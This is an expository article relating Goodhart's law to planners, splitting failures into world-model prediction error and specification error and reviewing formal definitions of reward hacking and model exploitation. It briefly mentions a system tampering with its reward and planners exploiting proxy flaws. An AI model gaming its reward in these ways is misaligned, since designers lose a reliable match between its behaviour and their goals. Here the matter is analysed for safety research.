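# Prediction Error, Specification Error and the Four Variants of Goodhart's Law

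## Planning with a world model and an objective, and the four variants of Goodhart's law

A planner is the part of an AI system that searches over possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score. It relies on a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system carries out a plan, and a specification, which scores the predicted outcomes. The specification can be a reward function, a utility function or a safety condition. A plan can go wrong because the world model predicted the wrong outcome or because the specification gave the outcome the wrong score.

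Under Goodhart's law, a principle from monetary economics, a measure that has tracked a goal well tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. Writers on AI safety usually divide the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. It is not obvious that each variant can be matched to either a faulty model or a faulty specification. If it could, an engineer would know which of the two to repair.

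### How a planner chooses

Suppose a robot has to take a hot lunch across a campus. The planner proposes three routes, and the world model predicts how long each will take. The specification awards 100 points for a delivered lunch and subtracts 2 points for each minute of travel.

| Route | Predicted time | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Road around the campus | 20 minutes | 60 |
| Service tunnel | 15 minutes | 70 |
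| Courtyard | 12 minutes | 76 |

The robot sets off through the courtyard, the route with the best predicted score. On Monday a porter has locked the courtyard gate, which the world model's map shows as open. The robot turns back, takes the road and arrives after 31 minutes, for a score of 38. The scoring rule is correct here, since a lunch that late is worth much less, but the forecast of 12 minutes was wrong.

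On Tuesday the gate was open, and the robot arrived in exactly 12 minutes after driving between the rows of a graduation ceremony. The world model had correctly predicted the ceremony and the gap between the chairs. But the specification had no term for disturbing people, so the plan still scored 76, even though the university would gladly have waited three more minutes for the robot to take the tunnel. A corrected map would have prevented only Monday's failure, and a penalty for driving through crowds would have helped only on Tuesday.

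Before departure the two days look identical, because the predicted score is 76 on both. That score is a proxy, a quantity that the system optimises in place of the true goal. In this example, the true goal V is whatever the university wants from its robot, and U is the specification that stands in for it. The planner maximises U applied to the world model's prediction, because nobody has written V down and the real outcomes have not happened yet. An error in either the model or U can inflate the predicted score, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find the inflated ones.

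*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use the same loop but learn their world models from data. Such a system condenses its past observations and actions into an internal state. Given that state and a possible action, the world model produces a probability distribution over the next internal state, the observation, the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of the task. To compare plans, the planner applies the model step by step along each candidate sequence of actions, for a fixed number of steps.

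Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They treat prediction and evaluation as separate stages because predicting the wrong future is a different fault from choosing an unsafe one among the predicted futures.

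The software does not always separate the world model from the objective. In the systems just described, the model also predicts the reward. MuZero, a planning program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards and the long-run value of positions without reconstructing what it would see. In such a system, one network both predicts outcomes and evaluates them. The two faults are still distinct, because the network can mispredict the reward it will receive, and a correctly predicted reward can fail to match what the designer wanted.

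### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach that defines the world model and the safety specification as separate components. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, since testers may miss serious failures. They want systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, built from three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit.

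In their formal version, a policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the history of observations and actions. A safety specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number from the same two inputs. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range.

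The verifier works from a world model and a specification rather than from the real world and the true goal, so Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds relative to the world model. One of their examples is a household robot whose specification requires it to clean, fetch things and move about without harming anyone, and whose world model covers different home layouts. Suppose the verifier proves that this robot will never hit a resident at speed. The proof can be valid even if the world model omits glass doors, in which case the robot may go through one. It can also be valid if the specification defines harm only as a collision, in which case the robot may leave a full kettle where a child can reach it.

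They account for the first kind of gap by discounting the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. It covers only whether the robot will satisfy the specification as written, not whether the specification captures what people wanted.

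The boundary between the two components can also be hard to draw in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a robust definition of "harmful" would need to refer to a very detailed world model. The alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

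Better proof technology shifts attention to what people specify and assume. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann wants AI agents to produce formally verified software and models at far greater scale than people can. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a limiting case, in which the world model is a program that exactly reproduces the declared rules of a symbolic environment. The model's transitions then add no error, so any remaining error comes from what people specified or from perception, the step that turns raw observations into symbols. Few environments outside software have rules that people can state so completely.

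A full definition of harm is hard to write, so designers often use a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the proxy may agree with human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it when a system optimises the proxy. They cite Goodhart's law in discussing the safety specification, although Goodhart's own subject was closer to a world model.

### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

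In the early 1970s central banks began to target money growth because it looked like a manageable intermediate step towards controlling inflation. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, describes this in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had, until then, shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

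Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year and identifies *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the one containing the first reference to the law. In Goodhart's words, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as an offhand remark, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

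The better-known wording came two decades later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for comparing students the more everyone expects them to get one.

The two sentences describe different mistakes, though people usually treat them as equivalent. Goodhart's is about a prediction that fails. The banks knew they wanted low inflation, and they used a statistical relationship to predict inflation from the growth of money. The relationship stopped holding when they acted on it. In a planner, that relationship would be part of the world model. Strathern's sentence is about a badly chosen target. A university that aims for more upper seconds may forecast their number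 perfectly and get exactly as many as it aimed for, but the number no longer indicates what made it worth having. In a planner, that would be a fault in the specification.

Later authors have chosen between the two wordings to suit their subject. Dalrymple and colleagues, writing about specifications, quote the version that mentions a target. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, return to the version that mentions a regularity and study formulas like those lenders use for credit scores. A statistician fits a formula to honest data, and people then adjust their data to get a better score. The resulting failure is entirely one of prediction, because the formula's predictions become biased.

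A single text can also mix the two ideas. *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* opens with the wording of the law about bad targets, but then defines a Goodhart failure as a failed prediction. Someone changes one variable, expects a second to follow as past statistics suggest, and finds that it does not follow and that a different intervention would have been better.

### The four variants

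In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the idea into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, repeats Garrabrant's short definitions, with a basketball example for each.

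Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the amount by which the proxy exceeds the goal. The case with the highest proxy value is therefore likely to be worth less than that value suggests. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time of Garrabrant's post was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

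In extremal Goodhart, the cases where the proxy takes an extreme value are very different from the ordinary cases in which people observed its correlation with the goal, so the correlation may disappear. For example, height is correlated with basketball ability across the ordinary range. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

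Causal Goodhart can occur when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not change the goal. Garrabrant's example swaps the earlier roles, making height the goal and basketball skill the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts to practise.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal. Optimising a proxy gives that agent a reason to make its own goal correlate with the proxy. High proxy values then correlate with the other agent's goal and no longer with the optimiser's. For example, aspiring professional basketball players who know that teams select for height might lie about theirs.

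*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives ways to tell the variants apart. The causal variant disappears if one selects among existing cases by their proxy value without intervening to change that value. The extremal variant disappears when proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), but the regressional variant remains. Extremal failures can occur without an adversary, but an adversary can exploit them because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases at once. Garrabrant considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. This fits Goodhart's remark that people subject to a new form of control usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. Manheim and Garrabrant are more cautious about the connection to the original law. They say that the categories do not match what Goodhart originally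 discussed, because nobody had formally stated the law, and that the variants often occur together.

All of these tests concern how a proxy diverges from a goal, and none mentions a world model or a specification. They leave open whether identifying a failure as one of the four variants shows an engineer whether to repair the model or the objective. Garrabrant's remedies don't settle this either. Against the regressional variant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal. For the robot with the lunch, a better map of the gates and a penalty for driving through crowds would each tighten the correlation, but the map would repair the world model and the penalty would repair the objective.

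## Prediction error and specification error, defined and compared

A plan's failure can be split by subtraction into a part due to the world model and a part due to the specification. Let $P$ be the true probabilities of the plan's possible outcomes, and $\hat P$ the probabilities that the world model assigns to them. The planner maximises $E_{\hat P}[U]$, the average score that the specification $U$ gives to the predicted outcomes. The designer receives $E_P[V]$, the average value of the real outcomes under the true goal $V$. The plan's shortfall is $E_{\hat P}[U] - E_P[V]$.

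A third average, $E_P[U]$, is the score that U gives to the real outcomes. Adding and subtracting it splits the shortfall into two parts:

$$E_{\hat P}[U]-E_P[V]=\big(E_{\hat P}[U]-E_P[U]\big)+\big(E_P[U]-E_P[V]\big)$$

The first bracket is the prediction error, which compares U's scores for the predicted and real outcomes. The second is the specification error, which compares U's and V's scores for the same real outcomes.

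For the robot with the lunch, Monday's prediction error was 76 − 38 = 38 points, and the specification error was zero. On Tuesday the prediction error was zero. The university would have preferred the tunnel, worth 70 points, so the drive through the ceremony was worth less than 70 points to the university. The specification error was therefore more than 76 − 70 = 6 points.

These definitions require U and V to share a scale. Doubling every score in U would not change the planner's choices, but it would make the specification error look much larger. The size of the error is therefore meaningful only after someone has expressed the true goal in the specification's units.

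The prediction error also counts only mispredictions that change the score. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue for judging simulators this way in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They take the reward as known and look for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in reality. By this measure, a simulator can leave out the static on a background television and still be perfect, provided the static never affects the reward. A simulator that is 99 per cent accurate on average may still be bad, because a policy can learn to return repeatedly to the one transition the simulator gets wrong.

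### Two orders of subtraction

Suppose a world model gives a delivery a 0.9 chance of success when the real chance is 0.6. The specification awards 1 for a delivery, but a delivery is worth only 0.5 to the designer, perhaps because the food arrives cold. A failed delivery counts 0 for both. There are four averages to compare:

| | Scored by U | Scored by V |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
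| Real outcomes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The shortfall is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. For the same robot with the same faults, the way this divides between the two errors depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the world model first lowers the planner's estimate from 0.9 to 0.6, and correcting the specification then lowers it to 0.3. On this model-first split, defined above, each error is 0.3. Correcting the specification first lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45, and correcting the model then lowers it to 0.3. On this specification-first split, the specification error is 0.45 and the prediction error is 0.15.

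The two splits disagree because a misprediction costs more points under U than under V. The difference between the two figures for prediction error is the interaction term:

$$\big(E_{\hat P}[U]-E_P[U]\big)-\big(E_{\hat P}[V]-E_P[V]\big)=\sum_x\big(\hat P(x)-P(x)\big)\big(U(x)-V(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes $x$. Each term multiplies the model's error in an outcome's probability by the specification's error in its value, so the interaction is zero if either the model or the specification is correct. In the example, only a successful delivery contributes, giving (0.9 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. The shortfall of 0.6 therefore has three parts: a prediction error of 0.15, which would remain if only the model were wrong; a specification error of 0.3, which would remain if only the specification were wrong; and an interaction of 0.15, which arises only because both are wrong.

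Demographers face the same problem when they compare, say, the death rates of two populations. One population may have the higher rate because it is older, or because its members die more often at any given age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a method for separating these effects that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Each age group's share of the population corresponds to the probability of an outcome here, and the death rate within the group corresponds to the outcome's score. Kitagawa gave one version with a separate interaction term and another that averages over the two orders. Economists use similar arithmetic to break down wage gaps between groups, typically with one group as the reference.

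Averaging gives the robot a prediction error of 0.225 and a specification error of 0.375. These figures divide the total of 0.6 fairly, but they are a poor guide to what a repair will do, because no single repair changes the estimate by either amount.

### Failures that need both errors, or either one

The interaction can account for the entire error. On Wednesday a second faculty holds its graduation in the courtyard, and this time the world model predicts an empty courtyard. The specification still has no term for disturbing people. The robot arrives in exactly 12 minutes, so U assigns 76 to both the predicted trip and the real one. Suppose the university values the real trip at 40.

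On the model-first split, the prediction error is zero and the specification error is 36. On the specification-first split, the prediction error is 36 and the specification error is zero, because V would also have given 76 to a trip across an empty courtyard. A nonlinear true goal can produce a similar reversal. The interaction term is −36 because either fault alone would have caused the full loss of 36, and the two together cause no more than that. Repairing only one fault is therefore not enough. The planner would still choose the courtyard if it had a crowd penalty but didn't know about the ceremony, or if it knew about the ceremony but had no crowd penalty.

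Wednesday's combination is plausible. Wang and colleagues note that world models trained to predict only what a task requires, such as MuZero, may omit facts that matter for safety. This training does little to make the model represent anything the reward leaves out, so two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in something the planner needs to know to act safely.

A video game shows the opposite case, in which neither component would do harm without the other's fault. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studied a game called Shooter, where a spaceship fires at three targets. A shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20. The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from the small patch around it. In one version the patch is too small to include the bullet beneath a target, so the model draws the explosion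 wrongly. The reward function is perfect by ordinary standards. It checks for an explosion at each target and gives the right number of points for every image that the real game can produce. In the garbled image it detects no explosion and awards nothing.

After the one-point deduction for the shot, the planner therefore predicts −1 points for a bullseye that would really earn 19. The model-first split assigns all of this 20-point underestimate to prediction, because the reward function is correct for every real image. But Talvitie points out that the most useful reward for the garbled image would be 20, since it represents a bullseye. If V gives the garbled image 20, the prediction error measured by V and the specification error on real images are both zero, so the entire underestimate counts as interaction.

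Talvitie's experiments are consistent with this reading. With the small patch, planning failed when the program used the perfect reward function. Talvitie also trained a reward function on the world model's own garbled images, paired with the points earned at the same steps of the real game. With that reward function, planning worked about as well as with a perfect world model, even though the images of the explosions were still wrong. Talvitie concludes that when no available model can be fully accurate, learning the dynamics and learning the reward are "inherently entangled".

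Shooter also gives a reason to prefer the model-first split as a default. A designer has opinions about outcomes that can happen, but the true goal may have no value for an impossible image. The specification-first split needs such values because it applies V to whatever the model predicts. The model-first split applies V only to real outcomes, and its prediction error requires only the specification and a record of what happened. Its weakness is that the prediction error can be zero even when the model is wrong, as on Wednesday, when the model missed several hundred people.

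### What a gap between proxy and goal reveals

The planner works with the single number $E_{\hat P}[U]$, which either error can inflate. Afterwards, the designer may find that a plan with a predicted score of 0.9 was really worth 0.3. Very different faults can produce this gap:

| | Predicted chance of delivery | Real chance | Worth of a delivery by V | Real outcomes scored by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
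| Faulty model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Faulty specification | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Both faulty | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In every row, U awards 1 for a delivery, the planner expects 0.9 and the designer gets 0.3. The last column distinguishes the cases. To fill it in, someone has to carry out the plan or run it in a trusted simulator, then use the unchanged specification to score what actually happened.

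*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on learned world models for simulated control tasks. These models encode camera images as lists of numbers and score a plan by the distance between its predicted final encoding and the encoding of the goal. For each of 64 starting positions per task, the researchers executed the same 300 candidate action sequences. They ranked the candidates once by their predicted endpoints and once by the encoded images of their real endpoints, then compared both rankings with the physical distance to the goal. Here, distance between encodings is U and physical distance is V.

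The results for a model called LeWorldModel differed sharply by task. On Reacher, where the goal is a set of joint positions, the score's rank correlation with physical distance rose from 0.464 to 0.975 when real endpoints replaced predicted ones, so prediction error caused nearly all the damage to the ranking. On PushT, which requires moving an object to a given position and angle, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so better prediction would help a good deal but the score would still be flawed. On Cube, where a block has to reach a target position, both correlations were close to zero. The score failed there even on real outcomes, and Min and colleagues found the same in all five model families they tested. The predictions on Cube may also be poor, but this comparison can't show whether they are, because better predictions would not improve the ranking when the score is unrelated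 to the goal.

These experiments also show that the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Min and colleagues divided the prediction error into a part shared by all the candidates and a part that differed between them. The shared part was clearly larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of the 16, however, correcting only the part that differed improved the choice of candidates more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test that executed the selected actions, correcting the shared part was better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which part to correct. Still, an error that adds the same amount to every plan's score inflates the shortfall without changing any decision, because a planner only compares plans.

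### Model exploitation and reward hacking

The formal literature on both errors therefore concerns rankings. It uses Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states by taking actions. A transition model $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ gives a number for each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The value $J$ of a policy is the discounted total reward it earns on average.

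Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, keep the environment fixed and compare two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$. They call the pair hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi')>J_{R'}(\pi).$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A specification that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a plan above one that the owner strictly prefers. A specification that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner prefers. The specification can therefore safely leave out one room here, but not two. Which omissions are safe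 depends on the values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a specification that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same specification is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) carries this definition over to world models. The reward now stays fixed while the transition model varies. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if the policy set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

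$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

With $T$ as reality and $T'$ as the world model, a planner would prefer $\pi'$ although $\pi$ is really better by the same reward.

These definitions match the two brackets of the model-first split. Model exploitation is a disagreement in ranking between $E_{\hat P}[U]$ and $E_P[U]$, and reward hacking is a disagreement in ranking between $E_P[U]$ and $E_P[V]$. Both definitions require strict disagreement, so a tie on either side does not count. They are also symmetric, so it makes no difference which reward function or model is the proxy.

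Because the definitions are symmetric, they include cases that pose little danger. A true goal and its proxy can count as hackable because some elaborate behaviour scores highly on the goal and poorly on the proxy, even though optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change, and add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Similarly, exploitability means that a misleading pair of policies exists, but a planner may never find it.

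### One theorem for both

Skalse and colleagues proved that interesting unhackable pairs do not exist on large sets of policies. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they multiply along a sequence of steps. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one, whereas rewards can be any finite numbers. The proof therefore does not carry over to world models.

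*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this by comparing value functions directly, regardless of why they differ. Its main theorem requires that neither value function be trivial (giving every policy the same value) and that the two not be equivalent (ranking all policies identically). If the policy set also contains an open subset, there must be two policies that the value functions rank in opposite orders. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies close enough to that one.

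This follows from the effect of small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises one value function and lowers the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the functions rank differently. To rule this out, the two functions must increase in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to the whole space. The two functions would then rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption.

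The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Each of these sets contains an open subset, however narrow the margin that defines it. The theorem also applies when U and the world model are both wrong, in which case the comparison is between U under the world model and V in reality. If the planner's proxy and the true goal are not equivalent on such a set, and neither is trivial, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

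The paper also gives a construction that turns any case of exploitation into a case of hacking. It starts with the two policies that the world model ranks wrongly and counts how often each visits every state-action pair in the real environment, with later visits discounted. Subtracting the counts of the policy that is actually better from those of the worse one gives a new reward function. This reward is positive for the state-action pairs that the worse policy visits more often, so it ranks the worse policy higher. The original reward and the new one are therefore a hackable pair in the real environment.

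This construction shows only that some reward function could have produced the same wrong preference. The new reward comes from visit counts and does not represent anything a designer meant or wrote down. The construction uses the faulty world model only to pick out the two policies, and reversing the sign of the original reward would also swap their ranking. When the robot finds the courtyard gate locked, one can invent a scoring rule under which the courtyard was still the better route, but the university's own scoring rule was correct and the error was in its map.

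The converse fails even in this weak sense, because some specification errors have effects that no error in the world model could reproduce. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 each time the system takes action A, and another gives 1 each time it takes action B. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always takes A has a value of 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, while a policy that always takes B has values of 0 and 10. The two functions rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. No error in the world model can change either ranking, because the rewards do not depend on the state.

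### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't apply to the robot with the lunch, because it chose from three routes and a finite list contains no open subset. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that, given any reward function and any finite set of policies, there is another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first and that forms an unhackable pair with it. They gradually change the original reward until it ranks some pair of policies the other way. Just before the ranking reverses, the two policies must be tied, and a tie is not a strict disagreement, so the reward at that point forms an unhackable pair with the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line.

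No such guarantee exists for transition models. The 2026 paper proves this with a task with two states and three policies. Each state has one correct action, which earns 1, and one incorrect action, which earns 0. One policy is correct in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. The policies rank in that order under any transition probabilities. All transition models are therefore equivalent, so there is no unexploitable pair that ranks the policies differently.

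The paper presents this as evidence that exploitation persists on finite policy sets. In the example, though, the planner is completely safe, since even a wildly inaccurate world model would lead it to the best policy. The example shows only that partly accurate, unexploitable models do not always exist. It is still unknown which tasks and finite policy sets allow them. The result for reward functions is also limited, because knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't help a designer recognise one when nobody has written down the true goal.

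### The safe horizon

A misleading pair of policies may differ by a trivial amount, so the 2026 paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two transition models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each does so by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model error, meaning the largest amount of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. The planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9. No pair of policies can be misleading by more than the tolerance as long as the horizon is at most

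$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and a model error of 0.01, the square root is $\sqrt{400}=20$, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. The paper's simpler rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10. The allowed model error shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Planning over 101 steps with the same tolerance would require a model error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

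The formula follows from a limit on the error in the world model's estimate of any single policy's value. With a horizon of 11 and a model error of 0.01, that limit is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. If one policy were better by more than 1 in the model and the other were better by more than 1 in reality, the errors in their estimated values would add up to more than 2. This is impossible because each error is at most 1.

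This limit comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two decision processes. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the tightest possible version, which also allows the reward functions to differ. It therefore covers the whole shortfall, with U as one reward function and V as the other. Suppose that U misstates the worth of each step by at most 0.1, again with a horizon of 11. That error alone could put the estimate of a policy's value off by up to 1.1, and the model error alone could put it off by up to 1. Together they can put it off by up to 2, slightly less than the sum, because a wrong state prediction may already lose the whole reward for a step, and a specification error cannot lose it again. The interaction is therefore slightly negative in this worst case. Adding the specification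 error still matters for planning, because it reduces the horizon that keeps the limit at 1 from 11 steps to between 6 and 7.

Prediction errors usually grow faster with the length of a plan than specification errors do. According to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), a small error in each predicted transition can produce an error in the total reward that grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake carries over into every later state. An error in the reward model adds up only in proportion to the number of steps. The error from a specification that misstates each step's worth by a bounded amount also grows linearly.

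The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, and actual models can do much better. In a small example with three states and a horizon of 10, the 2026 paper compares one transition model with several alternatives. An alternative with a model error of 0.81 was exploitable by a margin of at most 0.66, while another with a smaller error of 0.64 was exploitable by up to 4.35. The guarantee would have allowed margins of more than 8 for both. The guarantee is also hard to apply, because $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those without data, and it assumes a known reward. The distance between U and V is even harder to measure, because that would require the true goal that U replaced.

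### Whether these are two errors or one

All these theorems concern finite sets of states and actions, and they assume that designers prefer whichever policy has the higher expected value. Within those limits, exploitation and hacking both cause the planner's proxy and the true goal to rank two policies in opposite orders. The main theorem covers both because it does not depend on where the disagreement came from. The sources still differ in that a reward function can reverse preferences that no transition model could reverse, and an engineer can check the world model's forecasts against events without knowing the true goal.

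For a single pair of plans, the label can be exact, because every wrongly ranked pair, apart from ties, is exactly one of exploitation or hacking. Suppose the planner ranks the courtyard above the tunnel, but the tunnel is better under the true goal. If the tunnel's real outcome scores higher under U, the specification ranks the routes correctly and the error comes from the world model, which is exploitation. If the courtyard's real outcome scores higher, the world model has not changed the ranking and the error comes from the specification, which is hacking. On Monday the real scores were 38 for the courtyard and 70 for the tunnel, so the failure was exploitation. On Tuesday they were 76 and 70, so it was hacking.

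Wednesday's real scores were also 76 and 70, which makes that failure hacking too. But one could equally have scored the predicted outcomes by V, the true goal. Crossing the empty courtyard that the model predicted would then have scored 76 and the tunnel 70, the same ranking as the planner's. The ranking reverses only when the real ceremony replaces the predicted empty courtyard, so by that test Wednesday's failure was exploitation.

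## Two published classifications, and whose mistake is being classified

Labelling a failure as exploitation or hacking requires a world model and a specification, and the four-variant taxonomy contains neither. Manheim and Garrabrant use a set of states $s$, a goal $G(s)$ and a metric $M(s)$. A regulator cannot act on $G$ because its knowledge is incomplete, so it permits only the states where $M$ reaches a threshold $c$.

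This regulator picks states directly, whereas a planner picks plans and must predict the states that follow. The formalism can still describe a planner if each plan counts as a state. M is then the predicted score $E_{\hat P}[U]$, and G is the real worth $E_P[V]$. But M now includes all of the planner's errors. For the robot with the lunch, the formalism doesn't record that a locked gate caused Monday's gap between M and G, or that a missing penalty caused Tuesday's.

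Two later schemes include the four variants in broader classifications, but they differ on what kind of fault the variants are. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar classify them as faults of specification, while Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, classifies them as mistaken beliefs.

### Five levels of specification

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) starts from an existing division of AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. That division distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer states) and the revealed specification (the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour).

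Krakovna and Kumar add two levels. The model specification is the best objective available within a chosen formalism, such as the best reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification is the version that a computer can execute, including the code for the agent and its environment. The five levels leave four gaps:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express everything the designer wants | Regressional |
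| Model to design | The stated objective is not the best one the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system exploits a flaw in the running code, for instance by tampering with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system's behaviour does not match the objective it runs on | None |

Despite its name, the "model specification" is a reward function, the best one in its class, and makes no predictions. It would exist even for a system with no world model, and an inaccurate world model does not widen the gap between it and the ideal specification.

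How the scheme classifies Tuesday's drive through the graduation ceremony depends on what the robot's list of possible states records. If the states record whether people are nearby, a reward function could have penalised disturbing them, but the designer failed to write that penalty. The fault is then in the gap between model and design, which makes the failure extremal, as when a robot breaks a vase because its reward function has no term for vases. If the states record only positions and times, no reward function over them can include a term for a crowd. The fault is then in the gap between ideal and model, and the failure is regressional.

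Krakovna and Kumar have doubts about this boundary. They say a poorly chosen model specification could depart systematically from the ideal and so produce extremal effects. They are also unsure where the adversarial variant belongs. An adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the true objective, so they conclude adversarial effects can arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation.

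*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial variant is hard to place because Garrabrant defined it by the presence of another agent and the other variants largely in statistical terms. It is hard to show that categories defined in different vocabularies are mutually exclusive or cover every case. Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are underlying single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

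One of the scheme's two creators had at first placed the adversarial variant among the problems that emerge after the design stage, and still endorsed the mapping in a later comment. But the post had drawn little discussion, which the creator took as a sign that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than it had seemed.

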